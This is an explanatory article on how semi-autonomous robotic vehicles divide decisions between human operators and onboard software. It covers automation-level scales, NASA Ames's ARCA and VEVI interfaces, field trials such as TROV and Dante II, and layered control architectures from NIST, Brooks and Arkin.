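# Semi-autonomous robotic vehicles: how control architectures divide decisions between the human operator and the onboard software

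## The decisions a vehicle has to make, and the ways to divide them

A semi-autonomous robotic vehicle has onboard software that makes some of the driving or mission decisions, while a human operator makes or can make others. Examples include planetary rovers and many underwater vehicles, uncrewed aircraft and automated taxis. The operator may sit inside the vehicle but often works far away, because many of these vehicles go where keeping people alive is dangerous or expensive.

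In the 1980s, the engineer Sheridan explained in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* why neither a human nor a machine can do the whole job alone on space missions. Sending a person is expensive and puts a life at risk. Full automation struggles with tasks that are unpredictable or come up only once, because nobody can build or program a special machine for them in advance. A person who controls everything from a distance gets too little sensory information and works clumsily. Sheridan thought it simplistic to set humans against robots and wanted engineers to study how the two could cooperate, which requires settling which decisions each one makes.

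### Two loops and a link

The operator works at a control station with screens and some means of input, such as a hand controller, a mouse or a map to click on. The vehicle carries sensors, motors and usually a computer with some ability to act without a new command. *Collaborative Control*, Fong's 1998 doctoral thesis proposal, depicts this arrangement as two loops separated by distance or time. In the local loop, the operator looks at a display, moves a control and sees the display change. In the remote loop, the vehicle's sensors register the surroundings, its computer works out a response and its wheels or thrusters carry it out. A communication link between the loops carries commands to the vehicle and sensor data back to the operator.

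Sheridan's version has a computer on each side. The one beside the operator translates, predicts and presents information in a form the operator can use, while the one at the remote site runs the sensors and motors. If the onboard software makes a decision, the vehicle can still act on it when the link is slow or dead. If the operator makes it, its quality depends on the link's bandwidth and delay, and on the operator's skill, attention and reaction time. Delay was the original reason for moving decisions on board, but Sheridan points out that the move helps even without delay, because a machine can react to an imminent collision faster than a distant person.

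A single drive requires decisions on very different time scales. The slowest is the mission goal, such as which crater to visit or which wreck to inspect. Next comes the route, which may stay the same for a whole trip. The vehicle needs a new local path around the next boulder or parked van every few metres, and its speed and steering need constant correction. The emergency stop is the fastest decision. A vehicle may go for weeks without needing one, but when it does, the decision must be made within a fraction of a second.

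Each of these decisions can be made by a different person or part of the vehicle. For a rover surveying a desert, geologists might choose the outcrop, and an operator might draw a route to it on a map. Onboard software then picks a path between the rocks and steers along it, until the ground turns soft and the operator takes over the steering by joystick. In an emergency, a bumper switch stops the rover by cutting power to the motors, without any computation. Sheridan doubted that a general rule, such as giving slow decisions to people and fast ones to machines, could settle the division. He thought designers would probably have to decide afresh in each context what to control by hand and what to leave to the computer.

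### Teleoperation, supervision, sharing and trading

In teleoperation, a person steers the vehicle from a distance with continuous low-level commands. Sheridan uses the word more broadly, for anything that extends a person's sensing and handling to a remote place. *Integration of Advanced Teleoperation Technologies for Control of Space Robots* (Stagnaro, 1992) is closer to the narrow sense, using the term only for direct manual control with delays of less than a second. Between 1989 and 1993, a laboratory of MIT and the University of Maryland ran free-flying underwater robots this way, with hand controllers and several video displays. The operator then makes nearly every decision, so, as Fong notes, control stops if the operator stops, but the vehicle might keep moving.

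In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while the machine closes the control loop itself. STRIPE, a system that Carnegie Mellon tried on its Navlab II test vehicle in 1995, is a simple example. The vehicle sent back a picture of the scene ahead, the operator clicked a series of waypoints in it, and the vehicle's controller steered through them. Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Robot as Partner*, distinguish supervisory control from what engineers call fully autonomous control by who does the planning. A supervisor breaks the problem into tasks and hands them over, whereas under fully autonomous control the person gives a more abstract goal and the robot plans how to reach it. They consider "fully autonomous" something of a misnomer, since a human still supplies the goal.

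Shared control and traded control differ in timing. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, said that human and computer share control when both are active at the same time, and trade it when one is active at one time and the other at another. A car whose lane-keeping motor turns the same steering wheel that the driver is holding is an everyday example of sharing, because the angle of the wheels comes from both. Yoerger and Slotine (1987), in *Supervisory control architecture for underwater teleoperation*, proposed continuous, real-time sharing for Jason, an underwater vehicle then in development, whose fibre-optic cable could carry enough data to keep operator and computer working together throughout. (Their title shows how loosely engineers have used these labels.)

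*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* describes a research community still working towards a common definition of shared control. Sheridan elsewhere described it as a person supervising some variables while directly controlling others, which would include a driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) requires the human and robot to arrive jointly at a plan, decision or action, which can differ from what either would have produced alone. By that definition, the driver and the cruise control do not share control, because each handles a separate decision. The stricter definition is better for working out who decides, because the vehicle needs arbitration, a rule for turning two inputs into the one command it executes, only when both inputs affect the same action.

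Traded control is familiar from aviation, where the pilot hands the aircraft to the autopilot and later takes it back. Abbink and colleagues, who favour shared control for many purposes, concede that trading can be preferable when the handover leaves the person enough time to re-engage and respond. The person can then safely attend to something else until the handover. But somebody or something has to recognise every situation that needs the human and announce it early enough, which is hard when the limits of the software shift with weather, terrain or traffic.

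These arrangements can be freely combined. A supervisor may send a rover to a waypoint, trade control by taking over the joystick on difficult ground, and then go back to monitoring. A label such as "supervisory" therefore describes a period of operation better than a vehicle.

### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank also supplied the best-known scale of automation. It has ten levels, and they are easiest to grasp for one concrete decision, such as which side of a boulder to pass:

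1. The operator chooses the side, and the computer only carries out the choice.
2. The computer works out the options, and the operator chooses among them.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the operator may ignore.
4. The computer selects one, and the operator decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects one and carries it out if the operator approves.
6. The computer selects one and announces it early enough for the operator to stop it.
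7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the operator asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program judges that the operator should know.
10. The computer also settles whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The important difference between level 5 and level 6 is what the vehicle does when the operator doesn't respond. At level 5 it stays still, but at level 6 it moves unless someone objects, so it will go ahead even if the operator is distracted or the operator's radio has failed.

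The scale is a flawed measure of who decides because it also measures what the computer reports to the operator. Levels 2 to 6 differ in the operator's part in the choice, but from level 7 to level 9 the computer makes the same choice and only the reporting changes. A single level also cannot describe a vehicle that handles different decisions at different levels. A rover could choose its own path at level 7 while its operator chooses the route at level 1, and calling the whole vehicle "level 4" would describe neither arrangement. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

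Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work behind a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. They meant the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

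Nomad, a rover that Carnegie Mellon and NASA Ames operated in 1997, shows what the stages reveal. Its operator drove by selecting a turn radius and a speed, with a "virtual dashboard" to show the rover's tilt, position and status. Safeguarding software was optional. Fong groups Nomad with systems that use prioritised control, in which one source of commands outranks another. With the safeguard switched on, a drive involved two kinds of decision at once, and they divide differently:

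| Stage | Choosing the turn and speed | Intervening against a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Rover's sensors, with displays for the operator | Rover's sensors |
| Analysing it | Operator | Onboard software |
| Deciding | Operator | Onboard software |
| Acting | Rover's motor controllers | Rover's motor controllers |

The operator decided where the rover went, within the limits set by the safeguard. No single level on the scale describes this, because the rover was near the bottom for choosing where to go and, at the same time, near the top for deciding which moves to allow.

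The early stages also limit how useful the later ones can be. Before his thesis work, Fong had built a safeguarded driving system around Koala, a six-wheeled robot about 30 centimetres long. Its infrared sensors had a short range, and it could not measure tilt. The problems Fong recorded included operators failing to notice obstacles and vehicles rolling or pitching over. Giving software full authority to halt a vehicle before it tips does not help if the software has no measurement of tilt.

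The stages can also overlap. Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe a robot that cannot tell whether its way is blocked because its range sensors return conflicting readings. It can wait, make a detour or drive on, and each choice may have bad consequences. Interpreting the readings is part of analysis, which comes before the decision, but whoever concludes that the shape ahead is only tall grass has more or less decided that the robot will drive on. A person who only interprets the readings may therefore be the one who decides, and an account of "who chose the action" can leave out the human's contribution, or the machine's.

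### Control, authority and responsibility

So far the word "decide" has covered control, authority and responsibility, which different parties can hold. Control means actually determining what the vehicle does at a given moment. Authority is the power, built into the system or granted by rule, to have one's decision carried out when another party would decide differently. Responsibility means being legally or morally answerable for the outcome.

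Suppose onboard software is steering a mine's driverless truck down a haul road. A dispatcher in a control room watches several trucks and can halt any of them with a button, and the software cannot cancel that command. Under the mine's safety rules, the site manager answers for injuries on the road. The software then has control, the dispatcher has authority over stopping, and responsibility rests with the manager, who may be off duty at the time.

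Now the truck heads for a parked pickup and the dispatcher does nothing. The dispatcher still has authority, but it has no effect on the truck, and the software is in control until the impact. If the dispatcher had pressed the button, the control room would have controlled the truck's motion for as long as the stop lasted. If the radio link had failed a minute earlier, the dispatcher would have kept formal authority but lost the ability to exercise it. This is why it is useful to treat ability as separate from control, authority and responsibility, as Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues do in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

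Researchers on cooperative driving have concluded from these distinctions that no one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than they are able to use. Real systems easily break this rule. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. The dispatcher has such a job. The trucks need no help for most of a shift, but then the dispatcher must make a correct decision within seconds for a truck they have had no part in driving.

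## Fong's Ames Robotic Computational Architecture

An operator and a vehicle must exchange messages to divide decisions between them, which was a substantial engineering problem in the early 1990s. A research robot typically consisted of parts from different makers: motor controllers, cameras, a radio, a planning program on a workstation, and a graphics computer for the operator. Each part ran at its own pace and used its own data format. NASA also tended to write its software from scratch for every mission, which was expensive.

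*A Computational Architecture for Semi-Autonomous Robotic Vehicles* (Fong, 1993) presents a common framework for such parts, the Ames Robotic Computational Architecture (ARCA). It was named after NASA's Ames Research Center, where Fong worked in the Intelligent Mechanisms Group. ARCA had to connect everything from servocontrollers, which hold a motor at a commanded speed or position, to the operator's screens and input devices. Fong distinguished it from other systems by its reliance on commercially available technology. He also emphasized how the components affect one another and how the whole system performs.

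A computational architecture of this kind specifies where programs run and how they exchange data. It does not directly specify whether the operator or the onboard software chooses the next move, but it partly determines this by limiting which commands the operator can send and what the operator knows when sending them.

Fong's group wanted to change how planetary missions made decisions. At the time, a robotic explorer could make very few operational decisions itself. Each subsystem had one or more specialists on the ground who interpreted its telemetry, the measurements it sent home, and passed their conclusions up a hierarchy. The decision then travelled back down before anyone transmitted a command. The group proposed to put position control, path control and safety reflexes on the vehicle. On the ground, software would condense the telemetry into a picture that one operator could understand,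 and the mission would need far fewer staff. Some decisions would move to the vehicle, and the ground software would take over interpretation from the specialists and select what the operator saw.

### Parts that run at different speeds

In 1995, Piguet, Fong and colleagues, in *VEVI*, summarised the problems that ARCA had to solve and described a system they had built on it. (That system came two years after Fong's paper, so its details need not match his original design.)

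Data came in several streams from several sources at once. The group distinguished sensory data, commands and knowledge; a stored map would count as knowledge. The programs that handled these data also differed in their timing. Synchronous processes share a clock and follow a strict schedule. For example, the controller of a robot's leg might have to compute a new force every hundredth of a second, and a late answer would leave the leg in the wrong place. Loosely synchronous processes also run regularly but are less tightly coordinated, which would be good enough for redrawing a map on the operator's screen. Asynchronous processes run freely or start when something happens, such as when a new command arrives.

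Delays ranged from almost zero to several minutes. Processing needs ranged from 0.5 million to 500 billion instructions per second, so the architecture had to accommodate very different computers. The modules also needed a standard message format so that engineers wouldn't have to write a separate connection for every pair.

These requirements restrict who can make which decision. A correction due within a hundredth of a second must come from a synchronous process on the vehicle, but the choice of the next rock to examine can arrive minutes later as an asynchronous message from another planet. ARCA could handle both, but the designer still had to choose a suitable place to make each decision.

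The group used many commercial components, which kept costs down. It drew its three-dimensional scenes with WorldToolKit, a graphics library from Sense8, and sent its messages with tools based on the Internet Protocol. Buying parts made the group dependent on its suppliers, so Piguet and colleagues designed the drawing module to be replaceable if WorldToolKit disappeared from the market.

### From the operator's screen to the vehicle

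The group built SYNERGY and the Virtual Environment Vehicle Interface (VEVI) on ARCA. SYNERGY was a communication scheme that connected programs as nodes on a network. A node could be a vehicle, a path planner, a simulator or a data store. VEVI was the node that showed the operator the vehicle and the surrounding terrain in three dimensions, either on an ordinary screen or in a head-mounted display whose view turned with the operator's head.

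To drive a rover around a rock using VEVI, the operator builds a path across the terrain. The path appears as a segmented line from the rover to its greyed-out copy. Before sending anything to the real rover, the operator can preview the path and, if a simulator is connected, watch a simulated rover follow it.

When the operator sends a command, VEVI places it in a block of memory shared with a helper program called CommTask, which acts as the communications node for that copy of VEVI. CommTask formats the message for the network and passes it to the backbone, which carries it to the vehicle's node. In version 2.0 of VEVI, every message also carried an identifier made up of the user's name, the machine, the process and the object, so the recipient could tell where it came from. If the formats differ, a translator node can convert the message on the way. The vehicle's onboard controller then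 carries out the command, provided it is a type the vehicle can process.

The network can also route the same command to a different destination. Piguet and colleagues describe an operator who guides the hand of a robot arm inside a virtual scene. The system can send these movements to a simulator, which works out the motion of each joint and animates the arm on the screen, or to the real arm's controller, which uses the same simulator to work out the joint motions. The group intended the user not to notice the difference. This is convenient for practice because the operator learns on the controls they will use later, but it is also hazardous because an operator who mistakes one setting for the other will be wrong about whether they are moving the real arm.

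### From the vehicle back to the screen

State reports travel in the opposite direction, from the vehicle to the control stations. The vehicle broadcasts its position and orientation, along with the positions of moving parts such as legs, arms and cameras, without needing to identify the recipients. CommTask at each control station collects these reports and passes them to VEVI on request. VEVI then moves the drawn vehicle to match. VEVI does not itself simulate the vehicle, so the scene shows only what the remote sensors have reported unless someone connects a simulator.

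VEVI had to redraw its scene more than ten times a second, because at slower rates users lost much of the sense of being inside it. A burst of data could have slowed the redrawing if VEVI had also sorted through every message on the network, so a separate program, CommTask, did the sorting. VEVI could instruct CommTask to deliver only the most urgent message, leave out messages about a particular object, or deliver fewer messages at a time.

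Piguet and colleagues divided the traffic into streams and sequences. In a stream, the receiver processes the latest update. Some updates may get lost, their order does not matter, and they do not queue up if the receiver is slow. In a sequence, every message must arrive in order, so the system has to store messages until the receiver is ready for them.

State reports belong in a stream because queuing them can leave the operator looking at old data. If a rover reported its position 50 times a second to a display that could process only ten reports a second, and the reports queued up, the display would have processed 600 of the 3,000 reports sent after a minute. The operator would see the rover's position from 48 seconds earlier, and the delay would keep growing. If the display instead takes the newest report and discards the rest, it is never more than a fraction of a second behind, apart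 from the delay of the link itself. The operator loses nothing of value, because each position replaces the one before.

Commands often build on each other. If an operator sends "turn left 90 degrees", "drive five metres" and "take a sample", and the network loses the turn, the rover will drive five metres in the wrong direction and sample the wrong rock. The same happens if the turn arrives after the drive. The operator chose each command on the assumption that the vehicle would already have carried out the earlier ones.

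However, the important difference is whether a new message makes the old one obsolete, and this doesn't always match the division between reports and commands, so a designer has to classify each message individually. Piguet and colleagues call sequences "typically" higher-level commands, sent at a low average rate. But a joystick sends desired speeds in rapid succession, and each should replace the last, as with position reports. A single report that a leg has struck something is state data, but no later report replaces it, and an operator who never receives it may send the next command on a false assumption.

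Guaranteed delivery can also cause a vehicle to carry out an outdated command. If the link fails just after the operator sends a drive command, the command may reach the vehicle a minute later, complete and in order, when the operator would no longer give it. A designer could prevent this by giving commands an expiry time or having the vehicle request confirmation after an interruption, but a guarantee of delivery and order does not by itself provide either safeguard.

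### TROV and HEAVENLY

VEVI's first scientific field trial took place under the Antarctic sea ice with TROV, the Telepresence Remotely Operated Vehicle. Telepresence is a form of teleoperation meant to make operators feel they are where the robot is, by filling their field of view with its camera images and letting their movements control it. Stoker's *Telepresence in the Human Exploration of Mars* describes an earlier season with the vehicle, in 1992. Her team had connected the camera of a 68-kilogram commercial submersible to a head tracker through an Amiga 2000 home computer. The camera turned with the operator's head, and control sticks drove the thrusters.

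Stoker wrote that under telepresence the human makes the decisions and in effect "servo-controls" the vehicle, doing the job a servocontroller would otherwise do. At Lake Hoare, a permanently frozen lake, all six members of the field crew took turns controlling the vehicle this way, in sessions that typically lasted six hours. A diver could stay under for less than an hour and swim only about 30 metres from the hole, while TROV could explore out to 330 metres on its cable. The crew found that looking around with natural head movements helped them stay oriented, although the displays were not yet good enough for scientific work.

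In late 1993, the Ames team took TROV to the sea ice near McMurdo Station and added VEVI. According to *Field Experiments using Telepresence and Virtual Reality to Control Remote Vehicles* (Stoker, 1994), people operated TROV for over two months, from above the dive hole and from a control room at Ames over a satellite link. They could drive it from within the virtual scene or through the telepresence interface. They did most of the detailed driving by telepresence and used VEVI mainly to keep track of where the vehicle was.

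TROV's sensors returned too little information for a detailed model of the sea floor while the vehicle was moving, so the team built its terrain models later in the mission. *Antarctic undersea exploration using a robotic submarine with a telepresence user interface* (Stoker, Burch and colleagues, 1995) describes the modelling as "near real-time", which suggests a shorter wait. *The Application of Telepresence and Virtual Reality to Subsea Exploration* (Hine, Stoker and colleagues, 1994) had claimed only that virtual reality compensates "to some degree" for long delays and low bandwidth. TROV supports that caution, because the operator made almost all the driving decisions from live video even though the system offered another way to drive.

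HEAVENLY, a robot from Stanford University's Aerospace Robotics Laboratory, divided the decisions very differently. It floated on a cushion of air above a flat granite table, so it drifted almost without friction, as a spacecraft would. It was the first robot that an operator could control from VEVI with task-level commands, which are single instructions that the vehicle breaks into steps itself. The operator could tell HEAVENLY to hold a position, or to fly to a drifting object and grasp it. The operator chose the target, and the robot's software worked out how to approach it and controlled the motion.

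VEVI's developers concluded that sending high-level commands from a virtual scene was much more efficient than sending low-level ones, and that good sensing of the surroundings was critical. They learned this under favourable conditions, on a smooth laboratory table where the robot's software had to deal with a moving target but not with rocks, mud or poor visibility. HEAVENLY therefore shows that the messages and the interface could support this division between operator and software, but provides much less evidence of how well it would work in the field.

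### Dante II on Mount Spurr

Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Dante II* reports that eight volcanologists died in two events in 1993 while sampling and monitoring volcanoes. In July 1994, Carnegie Mellon's Dante II, an eight-legged robot about three metres tall and weighing some 770 kilograms, climbed down into the crater of Mount Spurr in Alaska. A cable anchored at the rim supported it on the steep slope.

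The operators sat 120 kilometres away. *Dante II* (Bares and Wettergreen, 1999) reports that they used both supervisory control and direct teleoperation. According to Discover (1995), the robot walked by itself in the direction the researchers had given it when the terrain was not too difficult, and the researchers controlled it directly when necessary. The robot's autonomy on this descent therefore depended on the terrain and never extended to choosing where to go.

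During the autonomous stretches, software controlled the walking. Wettergreen, Pangels and Bares (1995), in *Behavior-based Gait Execution for the Dante II Walking Robot*, describe a network of asynchronous processes that maintained the robot's stepping cycle and posture and reacted to bumps and slips. A person who chose a heading therefore left many smaller decisions to the gait controller, including some that affected whether the robot stayed upright.

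The operators also had far better information than TROV's operators had. Dante II scanned the terrain with a laser and measured the forces on its legs and cable, and VEVI displayed both. The terrain maps arrived quickly enough for the operators to plan a path and check that the robot's body would clear the ground. VEVI's developers thought the data was rich enough to control the robot without camera views, but the team also had video on the mountain and didn't test this there.

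The robot fell on the way out, after it had completed its main mission. Time's *Dante Tours the Inferno* attributes the fall to a misstep. According to Discover, warm weather melted nearly two metres of snow during the robot's week in the crater, exposing three boulders in its path that it could not climb over. It backed away, stepped on some particularly soft ash and toppled over. A helicopter then tried to lift it by its cable, but the cable broke and the robot tumbled about ten metres further down.

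This description does not show whether an operator or the gait controller was in control when the robot fell. Different parties may have made the decisions that led to the fall, including the route back, the retreat from the boulders and the placing of the foot. If an operator ordered the retreat under supervisory control, the software placed the foot. If an operator was controlling the robot directly, that person had to judge the ash from a distance, and a laser scan shows the shape of a surface but not how soft it is. Better records would identify who gave the last command, but they might not show that anyone had the information to give a better one.

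Dante II depended largely on the people watching it to notice when its software needed help. Bares and Wettergreen concluded that future autonomous systems should detect when they need human support rather than rely on constant oversight. Fong's later work on collaborative control, in which the robot sends questions to the human, pursued a similar idea.

### Marsokhod on Kilauea

Marsokhod, a Russian rover with six wheels and a jointed body, was a candidate for a future Mars mission. In March 1995, the Ames group rehearsed such missions by driving it on the Kilauea volcano in Hawaii. Separate science teams for the Moon and Mars worked from a control centre at Ames, connected to the rover by satellite. They had a scientific objective to achieve and knew the site only from high-altitude photographs, so they faced roughly the uncertainty of a real mission.

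The scientists decided what to investigate, but the group did not yet have task-level control of the rover, so people had to break each task into smaller commands instead of sending it whole from VEVI. The rover's sensors also returned relatively little data about its surroundings. For both reasons, VEVI could do little to compensate for the communication delay and served mainly to show the operators where the rover was. The group gained task-level control of Marsokhod only after Kilauea.

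This seems at odds with Stoker's account of a trial the year before, which describes Marsokhod as capable of autonomous traverses. In that trial, the team in Los Angeles drove the rover at Amboy Crater in California's Mojave Desert, once with a long delay to imitate Mars and once with live video to imitate the Moon. Perhaps the rover had an autonomous function that operators could not use because VEVI had no command for it, or perhaps its equipment changed between the trials.

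Across these trials the same interface worked with a submersible, a floating laboratory robot, a walking machine and a wheeled rover, which is good evidence for Fong's claim that a common framework makes integration easier. But Piguet and colleagues admit that earlier versions of VEVI needed special code for each application, and by version 2.0 a change in one place often caused side effects in another. The developers froze that version and rewrote it. The trials were demonstrations, with no comparison group doing the same work from a conventional control room, so they don't show how much faster or safer the new arrangement was.

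### What the messages settle about authority

The architecture influences authority most directly through the set of available commands. The group wanted VEVI to support both high-level and low-level commands, but the vehicle also has to accept them. MEL, the group's own test rover, at first accepted only rates of movement, so its operator had to steer. If a vehicle accepted only destinations, an operator who disagreed with its path would have no command for changing it, even if they nominally had authority over the path. A designer who leaves out a command is therefore making a decision about authority, perhaps without noticing.

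SYNERGY was much more open about who could take part. Control stations could join or leave during a mission, and the group hoped that scientists and members of the public would eventually connect from their offices and homes. *Operator Interfaces and Network-Based Participation for Dante II* (Fong, Pangels and colleagues, 1995) describes how satellite transmission, message communications and a web server let outsiders take part in the Dante II mission. Sites around the country displayed the robot's telemetry and terrain maps in VEVI, which gave viewers information but no authority over the vehicle.

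When several operators shared a scene, VEVI drew the others as floating heads that showed where each was looking. The group tested versions in which clicking on a head opened a text conversation or an audio channel, so that operators could agree on what to do. But Piguet and colleagues describe no ranking to settle cases where operators fail to agree and two stations send the same rover in different directions. The identifier on each message helps establish afterwards who was responsible, but it doesn't show whether the sender was entitled to give the command. Guaranteed delivery would only ensure that both commands arrived. The designer has to add a rule for arbitration, which might be as simple as accepting commands from only one station at a time.

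The architecture leaves a similar gap between the operator and the onboard software. VEVI's developers wanted vehicles to have reflexes that avoid obstacles or halt when they sense a hazard, and those reflexes belong to the layered software on board. The network can carry a drive command to the vehicle and a hazard report back to the operator, but it does not determine whether the operator may override a reflex that has stopped the vehicle, or what the vehicle should do when messages stop arriving. Piguet and colleagues regarded it as an advantage that a missing node would often remove only some extended capability and let the experiment continue. That is fine if the missing node only renders graphics, but if it checked paths for obstacles, the operator would take over its decisions without being alerted.

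VEVI's developers named the virtual scene's dependence on remote sensors as the main drawback of their approach. When sensing degrades, the scene becomes less useful and sometimes misleading. A faulty camera tends to produce a visibly bad picture, but a computer-drawn rover on computer-drawn terrain can look equally crisp whether the underlying measurements are good, poor or several minutes old. If reports stop arriving, the last position stays on the screen, and the operator may mistake a vehicle that has lost contact for one that is standing still.

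As a remedy, the developers suggested notifying the operator more rigorously about degraded information and relying more on simulations that predict how the vehicle will move. Version 2.0 already supported some of this. Its messages included a time and a field for the validity of the reported position, which a display could use to fade or flag a vehicle whose position was doubtful. It could also mix simulated motion with sensed data, although the group had not relied on this much in the field. A simulated rover will drive smoothly across ground where the real one has become stuck, so the operator needs to be able to tell which one is on the screen.

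## Layers of onboard software and where a human command enters

The effect of a command sent over a network such as ARCA depends on which onboard program receives it. Engineers usually arrange these programs in layers, with the fastest decisions, such as wheel angles, near the motors and the slowest, such as routes, at the top. An operator who sends a wheel angle takes over the work of several layers, whereas one who sends a destination leaves most of them running. In both cases, the software needs a way to handle conflicts between the operator's command and the output of any layer that is still active.

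### The NIST hierarchy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed its Real-time Control System (RCS) for industrial robots and later adapted it to vehicles. Each RCS module receives a goal from the module above, breaks it into simpler, shorter-term subgoals and passes these down. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) describes a version for military vehicles. The timings below come from that paper, and the decisions are made-up examples for a scout vehicle on its way to a lookout point.

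| Level | Example of a decision | Looks ahead | Plans again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the track at the gate and follow the edge of the wood | 1 minute | Every 5 seconds |
| Subsystem | Pass a tree stump on the left | 5 seconds | Every half second |
| Primitive | Follow a smooth curve at a steady speed | Half a second | Every 50 milliseconds |
| Servo | Turn the steering motor to a certain position | 50 milliseconds | Every 5 milliseconds |

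Four higher levels coordinate groups of vehicles, and the highest plans 24 hours ahead for a battalion of 160 or more vehicles. Every level simulates possible plans in a model of the world at a suitable scale and compares their advantages and disadvantages. If there is a ditch beside the stump, the Subsystem level can look for another way past within half a second. The Vehicle level has to change its plan only if the detour prevents the vehicle from reaching its subgoal or makes it late.

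People or software can fill the positions in this hierarchy, so a person could in principle enter commands at any level. A driver who replaces the Subsystem level sends the Primitive level the same kind of subgoals the software would have sent, and the levels below work as before. The levels above still receive status reports and can replan from the vehicle's new position. Any two modules can exchange information, but commands pass only from a supervisor to its subordinates, so rank settles conflicts. If the driver took over without displacing the software supervisor, the Primitive level would have two supervisors and no rule for choosing between their commands.

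*Control System Architecture for a Remotely Operated Unmanned Land Vehicle* (Szabo, Scott and colleagues) describes an earlier use of RCS on two remotely operated combat vehicles for a US Army programme called TEAM. The operator's steering, brake and throttle signals entered at the Primitive level, where a program converted them into positions for the vehicle's controls. The developers reserved the level above for finding obstacle-free paths but did not plan to build that function within the programme, so the operator found the paths instead.

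The TEAM vehicles could also retrace a path that the operator had driven earlier. The operator set the speed, as with cruise control. The software compared the vehicle's position with the recorded points and steered to reduce the difference. It had no other information about the route, so safety depended on the operator's choice of path and on how consistently the navigation system measured position.

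The Primitive level also had a reflex that brought the vehicle to a smooth halt if the operator's signals stopped arriving or a sensor detected an obstacle while the vehicle was moving. Stopping for obstacles is hard to reconcile with the statement by Albus and colleagues that vehicles built on 4D/RCS will "always obey direct orders from human commanders". An operator who holds the throttle down in front of an obstacle is giving a direct order, and a TEAM vehicle would stop anyway. Albus and colleagues base their assurance on the cost functions that rank plans at each level, but in that case obedience depends on how much weight the designer gives it relative to avoiding damage to the vehicle.

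### Brooks's behaviour layers

Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed the subsumption architecture in 1986. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, without a chain of goals or a detailed central model of the world. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting objects, the next makes it wander and the third makes it explore. Higher layers add more elaborate behaviours. All the layers run at the same time, and a higher layer takes over by replacing signals that enter or leave a lower one. For example, the exploring layer can replace a random heading with one towards a distant doorway, while the lowest layer keeps steering the robot around chairs. If the exploring layer fails, the robot goes back to wandering.

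The connections between layers settle every conflict in advance, but none of them carries commands from an operator. Klarer (1994) noted this omission in *A Multitasking Behavioral Control System* and compared dealing with such a robot to trying to converse with a very simple life form. Klarer worked at Sandia National Laboratories on RATLER, a four-wheeled prototype for a lunar rover that was meant to be teleoperated. He proposed two ways for an operator's commands to enter the control system.

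One option was to make teleoperation the lowest layer. The operator's commands would drive the rover until a higher behaviour became active and replaced them with its own output. The operator could switch each higher behaviour on or off, but could override an active one only by switching it off. To drive through tall grass that the sensors registered as an obstacle, for example, the operator would have to switch off obstacle avoidance, leaving the rover without that protection if there was a rock in the grass.

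Klarer's other proposal placed teleoperation above the layers, where it would send them false sensor signals. To move the rover forward, the teleoperation program would report an imaginary obstacle behind it, and the obstacle-avoidance behaviour would drive the rover away from that obstacle. The layers would keep control of the motors, so they could still react to a real obstacle in front. However, if the false signal replaced a real one, the rover could no longer detect anything behind it. Engineers investigating an accident would also have to separate real obstacles from imaginary ones in the sensor records. Klarer had not evaluated either proposal, and RATLER did not yet have the proximity sensors that both would need.

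### The operator as one more behaviour

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech gave the operator the same standing as the robot's own behaviours. Each behaviour, which Arkin calls a schema, produces a vector whose direction shows where to go and whose length shows how strongly. In *Integration of Reactive and Telerobotic Control in Multi-Agent Robotic Systems*, Ali treated the operator as another behaviour influencing a whole group of robots. Ali and Arkin (2000) later tested the idea on real robots in *Multiagent Teleautonomous Behavioral Control*. The operator sets a vector with an on-screen joystick, and the software adds it to the others, scales the total and sends it to the motors. This addition is a form of arbitration, although Ali and Arkin write that none takes place because no behaviour wins outright.

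Suppose a robot is heading for a goal straight ahead, with a rock in front of it and slightly to the left. The operator pushes the joystick straight forward.

| Source | To the right | Forward |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0 | 1.0 |
| Attraction to the goal | 0 | 0.3 |
| Repulsion from the rock | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The robot moves to the right and slightly backwards, even though the operator is pushing forward. Without that push, the forward component would be −1.2 and the robot would retreat much more directly. Doubling the operator's gain, the number that multiplies the joystick's arrow, raises the forward total to 0.8. The robot then advances at about 32 degrees to the right, though it may not clear the rock. Ali and Arkin warn that an operator with unrestricted gain can force a robot into obstacles or other robots.

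Adding the behaviours' arrows together can trap a robot that has no operator. Ali and Arkin built a dead end out of chairs between two robots and their destination. The robots drove in and got stuck, as expected, because the goal pulled them forward while the chairs pushed them back. An operator two floors above steered them out and around the side with the joystick, then let go, and they continued on their own. In a second trial, the dead end had a gap that was too narrow for the robots' normal settings. The operator raised a setting called Aggressiveness, which strengthens the attraction to the goal and weakens the repulsion from obstacles, until the robots squeezed through. An operator's command can therefore enter as an added arrow or as a change in how strongly the other behaviours push. Changing the settings is riskier, since the robots may drive straight at obstacles if the operator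 goes too far.

Ali and Arkin also simulated three robots collecting six objects. When the operator stepped in only while no robot could sense an object, the task took 67 per cent as many steps as it did without help, averaged over six runs. Constant steering often made the robots slower than they were without help. In a floor-cleaning task, where the robots could usually find uncleaned floor themselves, well-timed help saved only 4 per cent. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, because steering is useful when the operator has information the robots lack and otherwise mostly pulls them off a good course.

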